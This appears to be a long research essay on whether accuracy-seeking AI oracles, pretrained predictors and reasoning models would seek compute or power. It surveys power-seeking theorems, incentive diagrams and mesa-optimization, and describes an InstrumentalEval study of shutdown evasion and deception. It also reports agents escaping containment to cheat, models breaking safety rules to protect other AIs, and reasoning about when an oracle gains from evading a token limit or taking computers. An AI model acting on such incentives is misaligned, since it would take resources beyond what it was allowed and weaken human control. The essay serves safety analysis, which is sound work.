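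The best reply to Gallow is that an accuracy-maximizing oracle's goal is not chosen at random. His even odds depend on allowing that an agent may care how it gets a result. In his example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take over humanity's resources. A machine that cares only whether its answers are correct has no such preference, unless the interruption makes its answers worse. Gallow's result therefore gives little reassurance about such an oracle, though it undermines the idea that we could predict an oracle's behavior without knowing anything about its goals. His distinction between having resources and pursuing them still applies, because even an accuracy maximizer has to consider the consequences of a failed attempt.

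### When one position gives more power than another

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) tries to defend what is right in the claim that they will. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and he measures its power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and also extends the range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the larger range, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. He lists compute, money and energy as resources that might extend an agent's range in this way, though he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

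Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary but thinks they still matter, because they imply that an agent would give up other things and take risks to gain power. He also proves that many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power, which is a more serious limit.

His proof uses an example with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/9. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the rest with 1/12. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, to the second, where its chance of avoiding it is 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else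 prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 rather than 1/9. We cannot say which position an agent would prefer without knowing which kind of agent it is.

Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, so Tarsney expects the claim to be of limited use for prediction. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Seeking such power would serve nearly any goal, unless the agent is already doing very well or the attempt would require giving up too much.

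An oracle loses nothing by receiving free computers, since it can leave them idle. But this is true whether its operator provides the computers or the oracle steals them. Stealing also removes some options, such as continuing to work with the operator's trust, so it may not simply add to the options the oracle already had. If we know that the oracle cares only about accuracy, we don't need the ranking and can calculate which option is better.

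Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power. He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so the general tendency to seek power may still hold. That is reasonable for a wholly unknown mind, but developers train language models to respect people's wishes. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

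### Goals that training is unlikely to produce

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems cannot support predictions of catastrophe. Like Gallow, he distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To support predictions of catastrophe, he argues, the theorems would have to show that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but at most they show that agents would avoid being shut down.

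An oracle that takes a few processors without permission is much less serious. Much of Thorstad's case therefore does not apply to the oracle argument, but two of his objections concern the counting itself.

One is a thought experiment about a place he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single state in which a machine is off with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If the network is large enough, it offers more options than staying active, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. If we accept this, the danger has an easy fix. We could object that a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, but then we would be abandoning the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

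I think the best reply is to abandon it.

An oracle that cares about correct answers would stay out of Dreamland, however many states it contained, because going there wouldn't help it answer correctly. That reason depends on the oracle's goal rather than the number of options, so Dreamland is a good objection to arguments about most goals but not to an argument about accuracy.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave, or how it might easily have turned out, by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a person he could hardly have become, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, training doesn't assign goals by shuffling rewards among outcomes.

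Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They agree that designers try to specify good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is then about which goals training produces, and no theorem about rearrangements can settle that.

As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused. A chatbot's answer about such an extreme plan is weak evidence of what an agent will do when a small theft would let it finish a task. The OpenAI research model that paid fees from someone else's wallet is a more relevant example.

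### Paths from a decision to a reward

Another method examines one system at a time. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decision, its reward and the things that connect them. An arrow from one item to another means the first affects the second. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

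Their example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change those opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but this would no longer affect the reward.

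If the diagram is right and contains no path, the test rules out an incentive. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish whether controlling something would be useful from whether the system's decision can affect it. This matters for compute, which can be useful to a system that has no way to get more of it.

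Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different ways of training a system can produce different diagrams. The three kinds of current system differ in this way.

**A pure predictor.** During pretraining, the diagram is roughly

prediction → score ← compute

with another arrow to the score from the actual text. More compute would improve the score, so controlling it would be useful. But no arrow runs from the prediction to the compute, and the developers have already fixed the text. The predictor has no incentive to control either.

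**A question-answerer with a fixed budget.** Here some compute does lie on a path:

decision to keep reasoning → compute used → accuracy → score

Training can therefore encourage the model to use more of its allowance. The size of the allowance also affects accuracy, but the operator sets it, and the model's decision has no direct effect on it. The model's answers could still influence the people who read them, leading to a larger allowance and more accurate answers later. This indirect effect changes the score if the developers reward the model for a long series of answers and its earlier answers can affect its later allowance, but not if they score each answer separately.

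**An agent with tools.** Its commands can reach other machines, so the path may be short:

commands → extra computers → test result → score

Developers can break this path by blocking access to the extra computers or by making the score independent of them. Rerunning the agent's finished program on the original machine would make the score only partly independent, because the agent would still benefit if the extra computers had helped it find a better program. A penalty for getting caught leaves this path in place and adds another, from the commands through detection to the score, which may give the agent an incentive to avoid detection.

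These diagrams are only as accurate as the designers' knowledge of the system. If a supposedly isolated agent has an internet connection that nobody noticed, the diagram will lack an arrow and wrongly rule out an incentive.

The theorems describe a system that is optimal for a given reward, but a chatbot in ordinary use usually receives no score. A diagram of its training shows which behavior training could have rewarded. If training has left the chatbot with a goal of its own, that goal replaces the score at the end of the diagram. A chatbot that had come to care about the accuracy of all its future answers could then have an incentive to persuade people to give it more compute, even if its developers had scored every answer separately. Whether it had this incentive would depend on what it had learned to care about, which the design of the scoring does not determine.

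## What next-token prediction trains a model to do

The oracle argument assumes that the system pursues accuracy as a goal. The assumption is easiest to check on a pure predictor, a model that has only been pretrained, because we can write down exactly what its training rewards.

### The loss and a single update

Developers first split their text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

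L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all N tokens,

where xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 90%, its loss on that token is about 0.11. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6.

This is a scoring rule, like the Brier score, and under both a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting its honest probabilities. But a language model's probabilities are about what somebody wrote. If a quarter of the documents that contain the sentence "The capital of Australia is" complete it with "Sydney", the ideal predictor gives "Sydney" 25%, even if it has learned that the capital is Canberra. So a model whose goal was a low loss would still have a slightly different goal from an oracle's users, who want true answers.

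In each update, the training program takes a batch of passages from the stored text and runs the network on them. It compares the network's probabilities with the actual next tokens and works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly higher. Then it changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. The program then moves on to the next batch.

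The model's predictions don't change the training text. If a passage reads "The cat sat on the mat" and the model guessed "sofa", it still has to continue from "mat". It therefore can't make later tokens easier to predict by predicting badly now. Its predictions don't affect its computing power either, because the network performs a fixed number of calculation steps per token, however hard the token is. Training can teach the model to start a calculation at one token and use the result at a later one, but that only makes better use of the computation it already has.

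Suppose two copies of a network give the same probabilities on every training passage, but one is disposed to take over a spare server if it ever gets access to a command line. The copies have the same loss, so the training update doesn't favor either. If the disposition used up some of the network's limited capacity, that copy would predict slightly worse, and training would tend to erode the disposition. Even then, the loss would contain no specific penalty for the disposition, because the behavior never comes up in training.

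This is true even though more compute would greatly help the predictor. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that the internet probably contains lists that give the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Writing such a list takes one multiplication, but predicting it means factoring the product. A news story or the results section of a scientific paper can be just as hard to predict, because the model has to infer events that the author only had to report. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. The oracle argument is therefore right to assume that more compute would help a pure predictor, but such a predictor could become extremely capable without its training ever rewarding an attempt to get more compute.

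### Selected for accuracy or aiming at it

A low loss shows that training selected the model for accurate predictions, not that the model aims at accuracy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. A person designed the cap by searching for something that would keep water in a bottle, and it does this well, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system fits this definition depends on its internal workings, so we can't establish it from good results alone.

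The program that adjusts the weights is an optimizer in this sense. The network it produces may be one too, and if so, the network's objective can differ from the program's. In their example, developers reward a network for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The network might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the developers couldn't tell which until they tested it with a blue door. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, yet many people decide not to have children.

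A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning. Alex Turner, the lead author of the best-known theorems on power-seeking, argued in 2022 that reward is not what a trained system optimizes. On this view, reward strengthens whatever calculations led to it, and those calculations need not be about reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments to settle the matter, reports that Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. They could both be right about different programs. A program that estimates the reward from each option and picks the option with the highest estimate aims at reward because its programmers wrote it that way. Pretraining involves no such planner. The training program calculates the loss after the model has made its prediction, and the model never receives the loss as an input.

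Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about what the trained models are, but, as a commenter on the essay objected, his argument only establishes what the training task is. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* separates the two, and adds that a person is a next-sensation predictor at the same level where an AI is a next-token predictor. We don't infer from this that people want above all to predict their sensations. Likewise, we can't infer from the training task that a language model wants to predict text, or that predicting text is all it can do.

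### How accuracy could become a goal anyway

There are reasons to expect training to produce optimizers in some cases. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues compare two ways in which a training program can spend its effort. It can tune a ready-made response for each kind of situation, or it can build a general search procedure that finds a response on the spot. Let N be the number of kinds of situation, P the total effort available for training, x the amount of searching the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the cost of building a network able to do that much. Each situation then gets a total of

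(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each unit of inner search takes 20 units to build, inner search is worth building only when there are more than 20 kinds of situation. Internet text covers far more. People pursuing plans wrote much of it, so a good predictor probably needs to model planning, and a network that can model planning could reuse the same machinery to plan. But the fixed number of steps per token limits how much a pure predictor can search, and a tight time limit favors ready-made responses. Even a predictor that does search might search only for the most likely next token.

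Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list nine ways in which a language model might work internally. One is an agent that maximizes long-run predictive accuracy, which is the same as the accuracy-maximizing oracle. Such an agent might predict badly at one point to make later text easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues hope instead for a model that makes each prediction as accurate as it can, without regard to later ones. They assume that such a model would never "turn the world into a supercomputer" to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

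These two kinds of model would give the same probabilities throughout pretraining. Their predictions don't affect later text, so the long-run maximizer gains nothing by predicting badly. Since both have the same loss, which one training produces must depend on which it finds more easily.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this. They argue that once a model has learned how the world works, "predict the next token" is about as simple a goal as any, so there is little pressure in training to replace it. Caring about the future would be an additional step that pretraining does not directly reward. But predicting people requires machinery for long-term planning, and training might lead the model to use that machinery itself. They also worry about a model that learns to manage its own thinking efficiently but fails to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Such a model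 might treat the rest of the world as one more "cognitive resource" and start to reorganize it, which would be very close to Minsky's machine. They think this failure would be hard to detect from behavior, so we would have to inspect the network's internal workings or hope that the right boundary between the model and the world is also the more natural one to learn.

A predictor could also produce resource-seeking behavior without caring about accuracy. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may pick up human drives by learning to continue human text. This could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so didn't help with the goal their users had given them. People also want money and influence, and write about getting them. The writer janus, quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, calls pretrained models simulators because repeated sampling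 from them plays out a scene that follows the patterns of their training text. If the scene contains a character who steals computers, a good predictor will write the theft, and software that connects the model to a command line could carry it out. But what the character steals, and why, would depend on the story rather than on what would improve the model's predictions.

### Training on data the model has influenced

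The claim that pretraining gives no reward for changing the world depends on the training text being fixed. But people publish what language models write, and developers may later collect it to train new models. A model that made the web more predictable would then make later training text easier to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of feedback in very small systems. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve the system's score, *revealed* if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

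In their simplest test, a program guesses two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average 0, so 0 is the best guess for each. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes all uncertainty about the first number at the next step. A program that looks ahead benefits from this if the first number normally has a variance above 0.25. This is a simple example of a program making the world easier to predict.

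The standard training method adjusts each guess to reduce its error at the present step. Programs trained this way almost never learned to make the investment. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many copies of a program side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the programs often learned to guess high. A copy that happened to guess high got easier numbers to guess, scored better and so was copied. This required no change to the scoring and nothing like planning by any of the copies.

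In the second test, the program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, each side does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the program to count only the present reward, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. Population-based training often produced cooperation, so the program was in effect giving up present reward for future reward. This happened even when the technique compared the copies after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a copy that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it tends to be in the better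 row of the table when the technique compares the copies.

Looking only one step ahead was not a reliable safeguard even without the population. Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates how much reward each action brings, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only with a particular starting setup, but it persisted in much longer runs.

Krueger and colleagues found a remedy that worked in both tests. They rotated the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that when one program invested, another collected the return. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although the smallest populations with the shortest intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

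The remedy failed in their third experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article each reader would click. By design, seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often, so the network changed its audience however it was trained. Adding population-based training made its predictions improve faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they began. At the same level of accuracy, the audience had changed more than with ordinary training if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below.

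The 60% threshold bears on the dispute between the capability and design explanations. On the news site, where the training setup revealed the incentive, only the stronger predictors exploited it. In the number-guessing test, ordinary training hid the incentive, and a program that could easily have learned to exploit it did not. At least in these systems, capability mattered once the setup had exposed the incentive. It is unclear whether the same would hold for larger systems, because these programs were tiny and the experiments were built to link each prediction directly to what came next.

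For language models, that link is indirect and weak. Retraining on web text adds an arrow from a model's outputs to its later data in a causal influence diagram, so the incentive is present. Each update treats the text as given, so the updates themselves do not reveal the incentive. Developers' choices among models could in principle reveal it, much as the population-based technique did. But a model that made the web more predictable would also make its competitors' predictions easier, which has an effect similar to rotating the programs. This protection is incomplete, since a model probably predicts text in its own style better than its competitors do. It would be weaker still if a company compared its models on conversations with each model's own users.

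### Designing a predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI that is deliberately designed to have no goals. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to calculate the probability that a statement is true. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent, with very little ability to act on the world and no goal-directedness.

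They think a pretrained language model already lacks goals, because fitting the distribution of human text involves no preference about how the world turns out. They object that it models what people write rather than what is true, and that it may absorb human drives. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements, and the truth of X as one possible cause of someone writing it. In the Australian example, it could be nearly certain both that people often write "Sydney" and that the capital is Canberra.

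Bengio and colleagues share the early writers' worry that an AI maximizing its long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable. They try to prevent this in several ways:

- Training uses a fixed data set and changes only the system's internal parameters.
- Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system can't choose among equally good answers for their effects.
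- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which rules out self-fulfilling predictions.

The last of these departs from maximizing accuracy. People do read the answers and act on them, so a forecast for a world in which nobody reads them will sometimes be wrong about the real one. Bengio and colleagues accept this loss of accuracy to reduce the oracle's influence. They also acknowledge that a real network will only approximate the single correct probability.

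They argue that a hidden goal is unlikely to appear by accident. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would make it 1,024 times less likely. Plotting would also use computation the system needs for its predictions. This argument is plausible if a goal has to be written from scratch, but weaker if *Conditioning Predictive Models* is right that a good predictor of people already contains the machinery for planning, because directing that machinery at a goal might take only a few more bits.

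*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, tries to turn this into a theorem. Its central idea is consequence-invariance, which roughly means that changing what would happen when people use a predictor's answers wouldn't change its training score. If this condition holds, training can't favor a predictor for the effects of its answers. Ordinary pretraining on fixed text seems to nearly meet the condition, while the experiments with populations of programs clearly violate it. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, but Bengio's team distinguishes this from choosing an answer because of its effects.

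The theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, assuming that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common than they were initially. Consequence-invariance supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. Training that never rewards a goal directly might still favor it indirectly, for instance if a network with that goal happened to be simpler. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that predictors with agency make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. This is a counting argument, like the theorems on power-seeking, and it has the same weakness. Training doesn't pick a network at random, so it can tend to find a kind that is very rare among possible networks.

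Critics have raised more practical objections. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system has to act to learn what causes what, since observations alone often fit several causal accounts, and that an AI that can't explore will fall behind those that can. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can work out which experiment would be most informative and people can run it. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to get its data the same way. This would in principle let the system learn about causes without acting, but it doesn't address the concern that the system would fall behind. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that critics also doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and think it may come too late to matter.

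LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build such systems, has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Wiblin also reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes it can turn an honest predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. If the extended design works, it would answer the complaint that customers want agents. It would also need its own safety argument, because an agent's outputs are actions that somebody wants for their consequences.

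### What changes when training rewards outcomes

A pure predictor, then, probably doesn't meet the first condition of the oracle argument. Its training never rewards getting more compute, and doesn't distinguish a model that cares about its future accuracy from one that doesn't. The main reason for doubt is that nobody can yet inspect a large network and rule out such a goal. The condition's probable failure favors the design explanation, but only for pure predictors, which few people use directly.

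Most chatbots and agents have also been through reinforcement learning, which removes the features that made pretraining restrictive. The model continues from its own output instead of a stored passage, so its early output affects its later input. It can use more computation by writing more before it answers. If it has tools, its commands can alter files and machines, and its reward can depend on the result. In the earlier example of two copies of a network, the copy disposed to take over a spare server would now sometimes complete tasks that the other failed. Training would then strengthen that disposition unless the grader penalized it.

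Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after developers train it on human ratings. It may be predicting what a helpful assistant would write. But if a full model of the assistant isn't needed, training might remove most of it and leave only the part that pursues goals. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing in more pretraining or penalizing the model for moving far from its original predictions. These measures preserve the ability to predict but don't guarantee that the model only predicts.

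Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses agents that escaped their containment to cheat on their assigned tasks. Their behavior is weak evidence about a model that has only ever predicted stored text, and such a model's good behavior is equally weak evidence about them. Pretraining taught the agents in detail how people break into computers and obtain money, but didn't reward them for doing either. Reinforcement learning can supply that reward without having to teach the methods from scratch.

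## Reasoning models spend more compute without seeking it

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers comes closer than any other common form of training to rewarding accuracy itself, so the reasoning models it produces are a better test of the oracle argument than pure predictors. These models usually meet the argument's second condition, that more compute would raise accuracy, and they have some control over how much compute they use.

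### Training on answers that a program can check

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave one of the first detailed accounts of this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, skipping the usual step of imitating examples of good answers. DeepSeek rewarded the model for accuracy and format. To judge accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one or ran the model's code, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. To meet the format requirement, the model had to put its reasoning between two markers before the answer.

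The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward r, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
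4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in an answer become more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every answer's reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

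The grader scores only the result, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. But the model is rewarded for answering the current question correctly, which is close to what an oracle's users want.

### Why the answers grew longer

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's answers became more accurate and, on average, longer during training. The prompt told the model to reason before answering, but not for how long. At some point in training, the model also began to go back over what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

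GRPO can make a model's answers longer without anyone asking for it. Suppose the model writes 20 answers to a question, half of them long and half short, and that 5 of the long ones and 2 of the short ones are correct. Training then strengthens seven answers, five of them long, and weakens thirteen, eight of them short. After many such updates, the model will write longer answers. This only requires that long answers succeed more often, and the model needs no belief about computing power. In this limited sense, R1-Zero learned to improve its accuracy by using more computation.

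Part of the growth in length may instead have occurred because some versions of GRPO divide each answer's adjustment by its length. They penalize each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, which favors longer wrong answers whether or not the length helps.

Rewarding accuracy also doesn't always make answers longer. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) trained small models to answer questions about images. RL improved accuracy in models that had already learned to follow instructions, but their answers became shorter early in training and stayed short. When the researchers then rewarded length directly, the answers grew much longer and accuracy hardly changed. So a model can learn to use less computation when that works better, and rewarding length can teach it to use more even if accuracy hardly improves.

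R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed languages in its answers. The developers first trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They also rewarded it for keeping to one language, and a later round of RL rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1-Zero is therefore closer than R1 to an accuracy-maximizing oracle, at least in what its training rewarded.

### How much accuracy extra computation buys

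R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). We can't credit all of this gain to longer answers, because training also changed the model. But the same model then reached 86.7% by using more computation through majority voting, in which it answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

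Voting works when the correct answer is the model's most likely one. The table shows the effect of voting in a simple case where attempts are independent and there is only one plausible wrong answer.

| Number of attempts | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, more computation makes the result worse because it makes the model more likely to settle on its most common wrong answer. An accuracy maximizer would do better on those questions with a single attempt. If the wrong attempts were spread over many answers, voting would also help a model that was right 40% of the time.

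The returns are better when a program can recognize a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 1%, 100 attempts bring this to 63%, and 500 bring it to more than 99%. The correct answer no longer has to be common, because it only has to appear once. Mathematics now has such a program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to large amounts of computation, as Minsky's story assumed. But if q is zero, extra attempts add nothing, and in practice attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason.

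Reasoning longer within a single answer has limits too. Suppose that each time a model reviews its draft, it corrects 10% of wrong answers but spoils 2% of right ones. One review raises accuracy from 50% to 54%. With more reviews, accuracy levels off at about 83%, where the corrections and the new mistakes cancel out. If the model started at 90%, reviewing would lower its accuracy.

By 2026, the amount developers spent on a single question varied enormously. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI solved ten problems for under $2,000 each, after at least a decade without progress on the main result of each. Willison adds that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Counting only the successes understates the cost of solving such problems.

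### Who sets the budget

In training, a reasoning model determines how much it writes, up to a limit that developers set. If it reaches the limit before giving a final answer, the grader finds nothing to mark as correct, so training teaches the model to finish in time. R1-Zero could not earn a reward in training by raising the limit, so training never reinforced doing so.

Developers can also charge for computation by subtracting a penalty from the reward. For example, the reward might be

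1 if correct, 0 if wrong, minus 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens.

The best policy is then to continue as long as another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of being right by more than one percentage point.

After training, the user or the company deploying the model limits how much compute it can use. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs offer effort settings, which influence how much the model reasons, and a maximum number of tokens, at which the software cuts off the output. A user can also change how much the model reasons, for instance by calling a problem difficult, but only within that limit. When several agents work together, the operator can set how many run at once and for how long.

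### When thinking is worth the cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of such choices in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action that is valuable because it may change what the system does next. If a is the action the system would take now, and a′ is the one it would take after a computation c, the value of c is

V(c) = E[U(a′)] − E[U(a)] − cost of c,

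where E[U] is the expected score. Calculating this exactly could take longer than the computation itself, so Russell and Wefald proposed approximations, such as looking only one computation ahead.

The oracle from the earlier examples is 80% sure of its answer and could become 95% sure of an answer by thinking for longer. If it is calibrated, it has a five in six chance of ending up 95% sure of its present answer and a one in six chance of ending up 95% sure of the alternative. Either way, its chance of being right rises by 0.15. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, 10,000 tokens of extra thought carry a penalty of 0.10, which is less than the gain, so the oracle should keep thinking. If it needs 20,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.20 and it should answer at once.

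The value of further thought also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that more thought would move the oracle's confidence to somewhere between 60% and 95% but could never change its answer. The oracle would gain nothing from thinking further if its answer were only marked right or wrong, but it would improve its expected Brier score by finding out how confident to be. An oracle that reports probabilities can therefore benefit from more computation in some cases where a reasoning model trained with right-or-wrong grading cannot.

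Getting more hardware is a different kind of decision, because hardware produces no answer by itself. It makes later computations possible or faster, so the value of trying to get it depends on the chance of success and on how many questions would benefit, as in the earlier calculation.

A system deciding whether to acquire hardware has to predict how well it would reason with equipment it does not yet have. To decide whether to keep reasoning, it only needs some sense of whether more reasoning is likely to change its answer. R1-Zero's training could teach the model when to keep reasoning without teaching it to predict the value of new hardware, because how long it reasoned affected its reward on every question, while its access to hardware never varied.

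A more capable model could still connect the two. Its training text describes faster computers and how people rent them, and a model that is good at judging when more thought is worthwhile may detect that it is about to run out of tokens. A hard limit would then give an accuracy maximizer a reason to look for a way around it. Suppose the oracle faces a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens. If it needs 10,000 tokens and its software cuts it off after 5,000, it loses a net gain of 0.05 and would benefit from raising the limit. The penalty alone gives it no such reason if it stops well short of the limit, because a larger allowance would not help it on that question.

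### An experiment on the training itself

Training on checkable answers might encourage a model to plan to gain power in general, even if the training never rewards gaining it. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training R1-Zero had. They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released saved copies from many stages of its training.

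The researchers tested 16 versions of the model. The first was saved after training on example answers, the second after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the next 13 during reinforcement learning. The last was the finished model. Each version answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers six kinds of behavior: evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one prompt, an AI helping to run a climate conference learns that some influential skeptics may disrupt it. The model has to describe the AI's plans, including any steps that people might not immediately notice.

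GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for the behavior in question. Alparslan and colleagues counted the behavior as present if the score was at least 0.5. They then had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same answers.

| Stage of training | Answers showing the behavior | 95% interval | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75% |
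| After pairs of answers | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 78% |
| Finished model | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88% |

Alparslan and colleagues emphasize that the rate rose early in RL and later fell below where it began. The fall is better supported than the rise. Between the first copy and the finished model, 13 answers stopped showing the behavior and 3 started showing it. If the training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The early peak depends on a jump from 34% to 46% between steps 175 and 200, a difference of nine answers. The two judges agreed on little more than half of the answers at step 200. Most of the rise from 25% also came before RL, when the model was learning from pairs of answers. Measured from the start of RL, the rate fell from 38% to 12%.

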